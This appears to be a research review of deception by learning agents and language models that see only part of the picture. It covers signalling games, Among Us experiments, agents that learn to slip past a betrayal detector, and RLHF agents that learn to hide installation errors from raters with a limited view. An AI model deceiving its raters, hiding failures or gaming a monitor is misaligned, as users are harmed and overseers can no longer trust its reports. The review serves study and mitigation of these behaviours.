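The sceptical seller knows that any buyer would choose the apple at these distances, so it learns nothing from the choice and prices the fruits equally. This corrects its false belief, but the seller recovers only 0.25 of the 4.25 it lost to the bluff, because it still doesn't know what the buyer likes.

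When Alon and colleagues added a buyer that anticipated the seller's scepticism, that buyer had few further ways to deceive the seller. More reasoning helped the buyer deceive at first, but not much after that.

All these buyers maximise only their own rewards, without a bonus like the one Strouse and colleagues gave Alice for hiding her goal. But they are given a model of their opponent to plan with, and a learner without one might not discover the bluff. Alon and colleagues stress that theory of mind leads to deception here only because the agents' interests conflict.

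### Betrayal when each agent sees only the other's food

*A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) presents a game in which each agent looks for food in its own small grid but sees only the other agents' grids. Each agent therefore depends completely on the others' messages for directions.

Food that nobody eats may move to another grid in the next round. An agent can gain by sending a partner to an empty square, because the food the partner misses may then appear in the agent's own grid. But a partner that misses a meal gets hungrier, and hunger adds random errors to the messages it sends, so an agent that lies too often ends up receiving bad directions.

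In the reported experiment, a learning agent called Alice played against Bob, who was programmed to tell the truth, on grids of five squares. Over 100,000 training steps, Alice sent more false directions and fewer true ones, and earned more per step than Bob.

This shows a deceptive agent outperforming an honest one, but not that Alice did better by lying than she would have by telling the truth. Showing that would require a comparison with an honest but equally well-trained Alice. Pittaras counted any intended message that pointed to an empty square as betrayal, so some of these messages may have been mistakes, although their increase during training suggests that not all of them were. Bob also couldn't learn to distrust Alice, so her success is best understood as exploitation of a partner who always believes her.

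### When receivers stop listening

A partner that could learn would probably start to ignore Alice. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of learned communication, explains that when interests conflict, senders may send only messages that benefit themselves, which gives receivers less reason to pay attention. *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024) found a simple version of this in a game where two agents learned to communicate only when the sender gained from signalling and the receiver gained from responding.

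Honest senders suffer too if the receiver can't tell them apart from liars. Suppose a gatherer finds food 60 per cent of the time by searching alone, and that honest scouts always send it to food while liars never do. If 30 per cent of scouts lie, following their directions succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so the gatherer listens. If half of them lie, the gatherer does better to ignore them all and search alone. This hurts an honest scout that shares the gatherer's interests, because the gatherer now finds food 60 per cent of the time instead of the 100 per cent it would achieve by following that scout's directions.

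Trust may not return by itself. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), a study of evolved robots, notes that a population whose members neither signal nor respond can be evolutionarily stable even if communication would benefit everyone. A lone honest signaller gains nothing when no one responds. The learning sender that Calvano and colleagues studied could escape this state when its interests coincided with the receiver's, but that receiver noticed every change in the sender's policy.

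Receivers can also become suspicious without having met a liar. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses a repeated bargaining game in which a sender offers part of a sum of money and both players get nothing if the receiver refuses. A simple sender offers less after an acceptance and more after a refusal, so a receiver can push its offers up by refusing. A more sophisticated sender imitates one that makes offers at random. If the receiver is fooled, it sees no point in refusing a low offer, because it doesn't expect a refusal to affect the next one.

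A receiver that reasons one level further can detect the deception. But when it met a simple, sincere sender, it wrongly suspected deception, overreacted and lost reward. Since every refusal leaves both players with nothing, the sincere sender can lose reward too.

### Making messages worth believing

One remedy is to let senders prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. For example, the scout in the corridor might be able to show the gatherer a photograph of the food. If it saw food at the far end, it would show the photograph, because the gatherer would otherwise stop too soon. Silence would then suggest that the food was nearer, so a scout that saw food at the next-farthest spot would show its photograph too, and so on until no scout gained by staying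 silent.

This works less well if the sender's view is also limited. Suppose the scout fails to see the food one time in five and can't prove that it saw nothing. In one equilibrium with a bias of one metre, scouts that see food between 2.2 and 4.2 metres stay silent, so the gatherer can't distinguish them from scouts that saw nothing. The gatherer responds to silence by going to 4.2 metres, on average a metre beyond the food these scouts are hiding.

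Agents can't send false signals when they don't control what is sent. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) models two competing foragers that can change how much they explore after a signal but can't send a false one. The signals often removed bad equilibria in which both agents explored, and raised their combined payoff by up to 20.9 per cent.

Random error in the channel can also improve communication. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) found that a small amount of it helps at almost every level of bias in the standard version of Sobel and Crawford's game. The paper cites an example from the economist Roger Myerson, in which a sender releases a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations and the bird arrives half the time. If no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether the sender released one. A missing pigeon therefore reveals less than it would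 if the bird always arrived, so the sender becomes willing to use it.

Repeated interaction lets receivers respond to lies and makes a sender's reputation valuable, though a good reputation is only as informative as the behaviour the receiver has been able to check. Blume and colleagues describe a model in which a sender wants the receiver to think it is the kind that always tells the truth, and reveals everything if it cares enough about this. But repetition also helped the sender that pretended to be random in the bargaining game, by giving it time to build up a false impression.

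Blume and colleagues report a result by the economist Navin Kartik that, under certain conditions, even a very small penalty for lying rules out babbling and leaves only the most informative equilibria. Kartik's penalty applies to every lie, but in practice only detected lies can be penalized.

Pittaras tried to build such a detector, using a neural network to classify whether Alice was betraying Bob from 33 features of the game, such as hunger, rewards and messages. It scored 68 per cent on a measure that balances performance on honest and dishonest moves, compared with 49 per cent for a baseline that guessed from probabilities. When Pittaras used the detector's output as a penalty during training, agents learned to reduce detected betrayal to nearly zero, apparently by exploiting gaps in what the detector measured. If a lie gains an agent 0.4 and the penalty is 1, the detector has to catch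 more than 40 per cent of lies to deter lying. Training against the detector can push the catch rate below that level without making the agent more honest.

Agents could instead punish each other, but this requires them to trust one another's judgement. In *Deception in Social Learning*, Chelărescu (2021) warns that when agents can change each other's rewards, a hostile agent can train the others to act against their own interests.

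## What happens when the view is widened or narrowed

When a narrower view makes players cooperate less, deception is only one possible reason. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste. If the designer narrows everyone's view, three players might each cut their cleaning from 400 steps in 1,000 to 200 for different reasons. The first now loses time searching for the waste. The second has learned that idling has no consequences, because nobody can tell who cleans any more. Only the third deceives the others. It cleans when another player is nearby and idles otherwise, so that the others overestimate how much it cleans and keep cleaning too.

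A narrower view can give agents less information for making good decisions, make them less accountable, or make it easier for them to mislead others. Experiments that vary sight range or information about other agents have mostly measured reward or cooperation, which any of these effects can change.

### Team tasks, where more sight can help or hurt

When all agents share a reward, they have little motive to mislead one another, so a change in their score mostly reflects how well they learn and decide. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023) varied the sight range in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration*, using one map of a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. A flying scout and ten ground units must destroy a single enemy. During training, the scout and the enemy start together in one of the four corners, and the ground units start at random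 places. The table shows how often the team won from those starts and from three unfamiliar ones.

| Sight range | Training starts | Scout near the enemy's corner | Scout and enemy together anywhere | Scout in the centre, enemy far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.3% | 38.1% | 24.5% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 64.3% | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| 15 | 66.7% | 61.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| 20 | 72.2% | 70.7% | 51.9% | 9.0% |
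| 25 | 95.1% | 91.5% | 52.9% | 20.7% |
| 30 | 98.9% | 94.3% | 67.7% | 48.5% |

Wider sight helped greatly on the training starts, as expected when the main difficulty is finding the enemy. Yu and colleagues conclude that it also helped the team cope with unfamiliar starts, but the last column doesn't fit that pattern. Each figure comes from 20,000 games, so luck in individual games can't explain the dip at range 20, though differences between training runs might.

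In other StarCraft battles, wider sight made teams worse. Liao, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams with the same algorithm, QMIX, at three fixed sight ranges. They also tried a method that chose the range during training. The table shows average win rates over five training runs.

| Battle | Fixed at 9 | Fixed at 15 | Fixed at 21 | Range chosen during training, up to 21 |
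|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 10% | 8% | 5% | 11% |
| 8 marines against 9 | 45% | 23% | 12% | 47% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 40% | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 72% | 50% | 29% | 71% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 85% | 81% | 78% | 74% |
| Larger mixed forces | 69% | 57% | 19% | 71% |

Researchers call this trade-off the sight-range dilemma. An agent with a short range may not see the partner it needs, while an agent with a long range has to learn which of the many things it sees matter. Seeing more could never make an ideal team perform worse, because each agent could ignore the extra information. When a wider view does lower performance, the cause must therefore be the difficulty of learning.

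Some of that difficulty may come from the training algorithm's input rather than the agents' own views. QMIX uses information about the whole game during training, which Liao and colleagues built by joining all the agents' observations. A longer range therefore also added more detail to that input, much of it repeated. The individual runs varied widely too. For the mixed forces at range 21, the average was 19 per cent with a standard deviation of 27 points.

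### Choosing the range during training

The method that Liao and colleagues propose treats each sight range as an option to try. Before every episode, a controller gives each range a score and uses the range with the highest one for all agents:

score = average recent return + c × √(ln(min(e, w)) / N).

Here e is the number of the episode, w is the number of recent episodes that count, and N is how many of those used this range. The second term raises the scores of ranges the controller has seldom tried, and c sets the strength of this effect. Liao and colleagues used c = 2 and w = 5,000. Suppose one range has averaged 0.8 over 2,000 recent episodes and another 0.5 over 100. Their scores are about 0.93 and 1.08, so the controller tries the second range again in case the agents have learned to use it better. After training, it keeps the range with the best recent average.

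In a foraging game on a ten-by-ten grid, agents with a sight range of 2 learned fastest but soon stopped improving, and those with ranges of 4 and 6 eventually did better. The controller that adjusts the range started with short ranges and moved to longer ones. In a version with four players and four food items, where players must cooperate to collect the food, agents collected 80 per cent of it with the controller, compared with 34 per cent when they could see the whole map. In a warehouse task, the controller briefly used longer ranges and then stayed at a range of 1.

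The method beat the fixed range in 20 of 28 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in seven, although Liao and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. In several battles it mainly saved the designer from finding a good range by hand. For the mixed forces, a fixed range of 9 did almost as well. But with ten marines against eleven, the method did far better than every fixed range in the table, which suggests that starting with a narrow view can help agents learn to use a wider one.

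Other agents' experience can also distract an agent. In one scenario from *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (2025), agents that shared information without limits did worse than agents that worked alone, probably because they learned from partners with different goals. Agents with limits on both observation and collaboration did best, although their performance declined later in training.

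### When the range also changes what agents can do

A narrower view can help even a team that doesn't learn. Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026), in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, gave all defenders one fixed rule and let a central program hide part of the map from each of them. If the rule is to approach the nearest attacker, for example, two defenders may chase the same attacker, and hiding that attacker from one defender makes that defender chase a different one. Hiding the right parts of the map reduced the expected number of captured flags from 1 to 0 on a small grid and from 2 to 0 on a street map with 200 locations.

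But a defender in this game also can't enter the part of the map it can't see. Each mask therefore also assigns the defender an area to guard, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of limiting its view.

A bartering experiment has a similar problem. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained agents that grow one kind of fruit and prefer to eat another. An agent could see others' offers and trade with them only within a set radius, normally 4 squares. Each increase in the radius, from 1 square up to 20, raised the agents' total reward. Agents learned to trade even when they had to stand next to each other, though more slowly.

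When the experimenters changed how far away agents could see offers, they also changed how far away agents could trade. They attribute the higher reward to agents spending less time carrying fruit, which a longer trading range would cause even if agents could see no farther. An experiment to isolate the effect of sight would keep the trading range at 4 and vary only how far away agents can see offers.

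### Cleanup through a smaller window

When agents have separate rewards, a narrower view can change how willing they are to cooperate as well as how well they do it. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) compares agents that see the whole map with agents that see a 15-by-15-square window. The agents give weight to one another's success but have no access to one another's rewards. Each agent therefore learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what happens to the others, to estimate how much it would have earned in their place.

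The study tests two main kinds of concern for others. A benevolent agent benefits when others do well. An inequity-averse agent, like those in the 2018 Cleanup study by Hughes, Leibo and their colleagues, loses reward when it does better or worse than the others. The inequity-averse agents in the table also estimate how much each player is likely to earn from its present position. Without this look-ahead, an agent that has just cleaned looks worse off than it is, because the apples it helped to grow have not appeared yet.

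The table shows how many apples five agents collected in an episode of Cleanup, averaged over eight training runs.

| Agents | Whole map | 15 by 15 window | 15 by 15 window, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent, told others' rewards | 1,530 | about 1,900 | 2,196 |
| Benevolent, estimating others' rewards | about 1,280 | about 1,280 | 1,725 |
| Inequity-averse, estimating others' rewards, with look-ahead | 1,353 | 0 | about 400 |

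Benevolent agents harvested more with the smaller window, but cooperation among inequity-averse agents collapsed. The narrower view may not be the reason for the larger harvest, since the agents with small windows also trained for 7 million steps instead of 5 million and had different settings. The harvest can also be divided unequally even when the total is high. When benevolent agents knew the others' rewards, the poorest agent got nothing in all three conditions.

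Mohamed and colleagues traced the collapse to the look-ahead. The agents still estimated one another's rewards almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. But the look-ahead estimated another agent's prospects from a small window around that agent, often in a part of the map where the estimating agent had little experience. These estimates produced false gaps between agents, and agents that disliked being ahead responded to them. Without the look-ahead, the same agents collected 111 apples instead of none, and agents that knew the true rewards collected 573 instead of none.

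The controls point to an error of judgement as the cause of the fall from 1,353 apples to zero, rather than agents shirking where others couldn't see them. The smaller window changed the agents' information but didn't hide their behaviour from the learning algorithm. During training, the algorithm gave each agent a full record of what the others had observed and done, so no agent could exploit information hidden from the others.

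The study also covers Commons Harvest, in which seven agents share an orchard where apples grow back faster if other apples remain nearby. With the small window, benevolent agents that estimated others' rewards collected 646 apples, compared with 187 for agents that pursued only their own reward. With memory, they collected 482. Mohamed and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with the full-view results, because the training time and settings differed.

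### Seeing who contributed

Cooperation can also depend on knowing who did what. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) gives the example of a neighbour who leaves a parking space free for someone who is away. The person who benefits may never learn of the favour, and so has no reason to return it.

In Cleanup, an experimenter can remove this knowledge by making the players look alike, without narrowing anyone's field of view. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with groups of people and groups of learning agents in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. Both kinds of group cooperated when they could tell players apart and track contributions over time, and both failed to cooperate when players were anonymous. The successful groups took turns cleaning.

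The designers had to give the agents the concern for reputation that the people already had. An agent lost reward if it contributed less than its peers and, to a lesser extent, if its peers took advantage of its efforts. Agents without this motive might not respond to anonymity at all. According to the paper, most algorithms don't cooperate in Cleanup, and those that do, apart from the paper's own, generally don't need to identify individuals.

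Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner test in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, using agents that care only about their own payoffs. In each round, each of 30 agents chooses a partner for a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. Each agent remembers the last move it knows of for every other agent, and uses these memories to choose a partner and decide how to play.

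When agents knew only how others had treated them, both players cooperated in just over 40 per cent of games. The experimenters then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both moves. Mutual cooperation rose above 90 per cent, averaged over 20 simulations. With 50 agents it dropped to about 85 per cent, but adding a second observer raised it above 90 per cent again.

A simplified version shows why so little observation can be enough. Suppose every other agent defects if it knows that its partner's last move was a defection, and otherwise cooperates. A cooperator then earns 3 per game. If a share k of partners know a defector's last move, the defector earns 4(1 − k) + k, or 4 − 3k. Defecting therefore earns less than cooperating once k is above one third. Real learners have to discover these responses, so their threshold may differ. Still, when Leung and colleagues let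 agents use everyone's latest moves 30 per cent of the time, mutual cooperation settled at around 85 per cent.

The observers also led agents to choose more partners, an average of 4.26 different ones per episode compared with 1.5 without observers. Agents that copied their partner's last known move became the most common type, which made defection less rewarding. The result depends on how the agents learn, since mutual cooperation stayed below 80 per cent when they tried random actions more often.

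### When information helps exploiters

More information about others doesn't always support cooperation, because defectors can use it too. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents to play the prisoner's dilemma with partners they chose themselves. Before each game, an agent saw its opponent's last 1, 5 or 10 moves. In half the conditions, it also saw a number that identified the opponent. The experimenters ran each condition 20 times.

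Without the identifying number, the length of the history made no significant difference to the final level of mutual cooperation. With the number, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of games when the history was only one move long. It was above 50 per cent when the history was 5 or 10 moves long, and the confidence intervals overlapped with those for the conditions without the number.

Son and colleagues attribute the fall to how much each side has to learn. A defector only has to learn that it can exploit one particular agent, and it then keeps choosing that agent. A cooperative agent attracts many partners and has to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploits it. When agents don't know who their opponent is, what an agent learns about one defector applies to every opponent with the same history.

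Longer histories also had a drawback. A defector that sees only a single cooperative move can't tell whether the opponent always cooperates or retaliates when provoked. Over several moves, a retaliator's record usually includes some defections, so the defector can avoid it and pick an easier victim. Without identities, mutual cooperation therefore took longer to peak with histories of 5 or 10 moves than with one.

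This is consistent with the Cleanup result. In Cleanup, players had to recognise one another to track who had contributed, and the agents cared about their reputations. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents already saw each opponent's record, so the identifying number mainly made it easier to treat individuals differently.

Son and colleagues also varied who could meet whom. Each agent met randomly chosen neighbours in a network and saw only its opponent's last move. Denser networks led to more mutual defection. In one type of random network, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once each pair of agents had more than a 20 per cent chance of being linked.

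The suggested reason is that an agent with many neighbours seldom faces the same kind of opponent twice in a row, which weakens the future reward for cooperating. With the study's payoffs, cooperating with an opponent that copies the agent's last move is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above 0.2. Defection also spread more when the paths between agents were shorter, even when the number of links stayed the same. However, these experiments changed whom the agents met, not how much they could see.

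### Telling deception from other causes

The experiments on cooperation are good tests of accountability partly because agents have little chance to falsify the evidence. In both prisoner's dilemma studies, the simulator records moves accurately. The agents in Leung and colleagues' study also can't tell who is watching, so they can't choose to behave better only when observed. An agent could still cooperate once to improve its record and then exploit its next partner, but neither study measured whether agents did this to mislead anyone. The reputation-seeking agents in Cleanup get contribution data from the simulator, so they can't create a false reputation by pretending to clean.

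Reward measures can also miss deception. In the two-step feint game, for example, better sight cut the attacker's reward long before it stopped the feints. A team's score or a group's harvest would not reveal such a pattern.

Deception about contributions may also be most common at intermediate widths of view. A player has no reason to pretend to clean if nobody can see who cleans, and pretending doesn't work if everyone can see all the cleaning. Pretending can help a player only when others see some of its behaviour, draw conclusions about the rest and act on them. This is a prediction from the incentives, and none of these experiments tested it.

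To find out why cleaning falls when the view narrows, an experimenter could keep the view narrow and restore one kind of information at a time. Showing players where the waste is, but not who cleans it, would increase cleaning if they had been unable to find the waste. Publishing each player's true cleaning total would make players accountable again, but it would also expose anyone who had only pretended to work. So if cleaning recovered, the experimenter couldn't tell whether players had been idling openly or misleading one another.

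Comparing each player's behaviour in and out of others' view would help separate these cases. Suppose the third player from the opening example is in view for 250 of the 1,000 steps and does all 200 of its cleaning steps then. The others see it cleaning in 80 per cent of the steps when it is in view, although its true rate is 20 per cent. A player that idles regardless of who is watching would clean about 20 per cent of the time both in and out of view.

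Players could clean more when watched without being deceptive, since they may meet mainly where there is waste to clean. To test this, the experimenter could hide watchers from the player's view at random moments without moving them. A player that cleans in order to be seen should then clean less, while one that cleans because waste is nearby should clean as much as before.

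## Language-model agents and evaluators with a partial view

The small networks in the earlier experiments had learned nothing about lying before training began. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on text in which people bluff, make excuses and blame one another. When it misleads another player, it may be using a skill it already had rather than one it learned by playing the game.

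The calculations of when deception increases an agent's reward still apply to language models, because they depend on rewards and observations, not the kind of agent. The evidence about whether agents discover deceptive strategies transfers less well. In Rescue the General, red may have failed to deceive because it never happened to try a strategy that is rewarded only after many steps, whereas a language model can try one in its first game.

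### Training models to talk about what they saw

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a text version of Among Us. Four crewmates and one impostor move through a small grid of rooms, and each player sees only the room it is in. A crewmate doing a task sees nothing for several steps, so it can miss a killing beside it. When someone reports a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote.

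The untrained model won less than 20 per cent of its games as a crewmate. Reinforcement learning on wins and completed tasks raised this considerably, but the model voted for every player with equal probability. The researchers therefore added two training signals. One taught crewmates to predict the impostor after each message. The other rewarded a speaker for the change in

B = the sum, over living crewmates, of the probability each assigns to the true impostor.

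Suppose three living crewmates each put this probability at 1/3, so B is 1. A message that raises all three to 1/2 increases B to 1.5 and earns the speaker 0.5, before scaling. With both signals, crewmates won twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the gain came from the prediction task.

Impostors received the same speaking reward with its sign reversed, so they gained by lowering B. Like the bonus that Aitchison and colleagues gave red, this directly rewards misleading others. The impostors learned to copy the way crewmates talked and to accuse somebody else when accused. The untrained model also made counter-accusations against strong crewmates, though less often, which suggests that training strengthened an existing behavior.

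Crewmates also lied, often making up evidence against the real impostor, because the speaking reward depends on what listeners end up believing, regardless of whether the message is true.

### Playing from the rules alone

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used existing models without training them further. They gave the models the rules of a similar game, with five crewmates and two impostors, but no examples or suggested tactics. Impostors still came up with deceptive strategies, while crewmates almost never lied.

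Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used 2,054 games to give each of 18 models two Elo ratings, one for its results as an impostor and one for its results as a crewmate. An impostor rated 200 points above the average crewmate should win about 76 per cent of the time. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason had much higher impostor ratings than the others but were no better as crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI has favoured deception over detecting it. But the impostor rating, which they call Deception Elo, rises with any win, including one that comes from choosing victims efficiently.

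They also acknowledge that the models had probably read about Among Us and that the game requires deception to win. Later work with the same software supports the view that lying depends on the assigned role. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), which used seven models, crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers produced all 1,616 of their examples of false crewmate statements by replaying situations with an instruction to assert a particular falsehood.

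The form of the deception may also reflect earlier training. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games with Llama 3.2. A classifier labelled 91.2 per cent of deceptive statements as equivocation, such as saying "I was near Storage earlier" without giving details, and 2.2 per cent as false. They suggest that safety training discourages outright lies but not vagueness. But the classifier labelled crewmates' statements as well as impostors', so some of the vagueness may be how this model normally talks. No type of deception predicted who won.

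### What a reward for winning adds

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, come closest to repeating the self-play experiments with a language model. They first trained a four-billion-parameter model to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in three hidden-role games against a fixed opponent, Gemma-3-27B. The reward was based on wins and losses, with a penalty for badly formatted moves.

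The table shows how often the model won across those three games and three others. The hidden side has to conceal its role from the majority side, which has to discover it.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against the training opponent | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against an unfamiliar model | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
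| Hidden, against the training opponent | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against an unfamiliar model | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model better at finding hidden players regardless of opponent. When the model was the hidden player, it gained 22.5 points against the opponent it had trained with but showed no gain against an unfamiliar one. Each figure comes from 360 games, which is enough to detect a gain of 20 points but could have missed a gain of a few points. As the hidden player, the model seems to have learned the weaknesses of one opponent, as a robot might learn to exploit a guard that doesn't adapt.

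These gains are larger than those in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, where rewarding models only for winning gave unstable results. In Werewolf, for example, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. He and colleagues' model may have done better because the imitation stage gave it a competent style of play to build on. In the earlier study, rewarding models for correctly inferring hidden teams worked better than rewarding only wins, and raised one model's accuracy in Avalon from about 55 to 78 per cent. Models could also learn to sway votes, but this depended more on the design of the reward.

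### Incentives, permission and instructions

If games only draw out deception, explicit permission to lie should matter less than the situation. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents announce their next move in a resource-sharing game and then act. Their actions didn't match their announcements 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie and 65 per cent of the time with it. These figures would also include any agent that honestly changed its mind. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that bidding agents usually deceived by default, and that permission led them to fabricate more but not to win more often.

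*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that Gemini-2.5-Flash deceived readily when told to but much less when it only had something to gain, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was highly deceptive in both cases. The ability to deceive on request is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will deceive without being told to.

Unequal views can create an opportunity for deception. In Maze Guide, a game from *The Point of No Return* (2026), a guide directs someone who sees less of the maze. The guide earns money for each instruction, so it gains by making the route longer. Models sometimes gave misleading directions, even though nothing in the prompt asked for deception.

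These studies show that the models respond to incentives, but not that the listener's limited view causes the deception. Showing that would require changing only the view. In Among Us, for example, an experimenter could reveal every player's movements at the start of each meeting. A model that still invented alibis would be playing the part of an impostor, while one that stopped would be taking account of what others can check.

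### A language-model agent that sees too little to deceive

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did vary the view, but mainly the impostors'. Its version of Among Us is set in Minecraft's three-dimensional world, with two impostors and six crewmates. Normally, each agent receives images from its own position and a map of other players' last known positions. In ten games, the impostors had only a first-person view of nearby players and no record of where they had seen them. The impostors killed nobody in those games. One of the two models tested fell from winning 40 per cent of its games to none, and the other fell from 40 to 20 per cent, with its only win coming because time ran out.

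A narrow view eliminated deceptive killings because the would-be deceivers couldn't find their victims. Crewmates with the same restriction also struggled to play, so Ahn and colleagues gave both sides the map in all later matches.

Those matches show that language models can also deceive through movement. In a comparison of 12 models, the three best impostors pretended to do tasks 12.6 times per game, while the three worst did so 1.9 times. But in an earlier set of 192 matches, how often impostors pretended was almost uncorrelated with winning. Ahn and colleagues caution that such behaviour may partly reflect general skill at the game.

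### When the rater sees only part of the work

In all these games, the player with the limited view is an opponent or a customer, but it can also be the person who decides the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare examples of a model's behaviour. A program infers from their choices how much they value each outcome, and training adjusts the model to score well by that estimate. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when the model sees everything and the raters don't.

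In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater sees only a log. The numbers here are invented. Installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, doing nothing is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error message is worth −2. If the agent suppresses the error message, a failure is worth −4, because the user doesn't know anything is broken. A success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent would have suppressed an error.

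If the log contains nothing about the package, the rater must guess what happened. Let h be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure, and 1 − h the probability that the agent did nothing. The rater then estimates the log's value as −4h.

| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent value to a trusting rater (h = 0.1) | Apparent value to a suspicious rater (h = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
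| Does nothing | 0 | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| Installs and shows any error | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides any error | 1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The trusting rater values a silent log at −0.4 and an error message at −2, and so usually prefers the silent log. Training on those preferences teaches the agent to hide errors, although hiding them halves the agent's true value. The agent's behavior changes at h = 0.5, where a silent log looks as bad to the rater as an error message. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on their own version of this example, the behavior changed where their calculations predicted.

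They call this *deceptive inflation*. For each course of events, the overestimation error is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. Hiding errors has an average overestimation error of 1.8, compared with zero for showing them, because half of all installations fail and the rater overvalues each hidden failure by 3.6.

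*Overjustification* is the opposite problem, in which an agent gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Suppose successful installations now leave no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log. The detailed log is a nuisance to read, which lowers the value of success from 6 to 5. Failures always produce an error message and are worth −2. On average, the quiet method is worth 2 and the detailed one 1.5. But a rater who thinks a silent log has only a 10 per cent chance of meaning success values that log at 0.6. The quiet method then looks worth −0.7 on average, so the agent learns to produce the detailed log.

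Trusting silent logs doesn't solve this problem. A rater who thinks a silent log is 90 per cent likely to mean success values it at 5.4, and the agent can always produce one by doing nothing.

### What the theorem requires

Lang and colleagues prove that feedback from a partial view must lead to deceptive inflation, overjustification or both under the following conditions:

- what happened fully determines what the rater sees, with no random error;
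- the rater forms a belief from those observations and tends to prefer whatever that belief makes look more valuable, with a fixed pattern of random mistakes;
- the training method treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything;
- the trained policy is the best possible one by the rater's apparent values but not by the true ones;
- the reference policy is truly the best possible one but not the best by apparent values.

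The proof starts from the fact that the trained policy looks better than the reference policy but is actually worse, so the gap between its apparent and true values must be larger. That gap equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so the trained policy must raise overestimation or lower underestimation. Raising overestimation while looking better is deceptive inflation, and lowering underestimation while being worse is overjustification.

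The theorem doesn't apply if the policy that looks best is also truly best, as with the suspicious rater in the table. The theorem also describes the best policy by the rater's standard, given unlimited comparisons, and a real training run may not find that policy. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

Training can sometimes correct for the limited view. Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the training method, and the new method found the truly best policy in three of four small tests, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The standard method found it in none. In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs this precisely. Even if they did, some values would stay unknown, because a rater who can't tell two outcomes apart can't express a preference between them.

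An automated rater can have the same blind spot. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes a judge that grades worked solutions by their final digit alone. Any correct digit can come from valid or flawed reasoning, so more detailed instructions won't help the judge tell them apart unless it also looks at the reasoning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about an evaluator whose mistakes follow a learnable pattern. An agent that can perform well under changed conditions will learn to report what this evaluator would believe, even when it is false.

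### A critic that reads the whole record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, address the problem by adding another player, a critic that is also a language model. The agent's reward is still based on a partial view of its work, usually the final result. The critic reads the complete record and either identifies a deceptive act, with supporting evidence, or reports that it found none. A fixed verifier checks the critic's claim. If it confirms a claim of deception, the critic earns a reward and the agent receives a penalty. Both keep learning.

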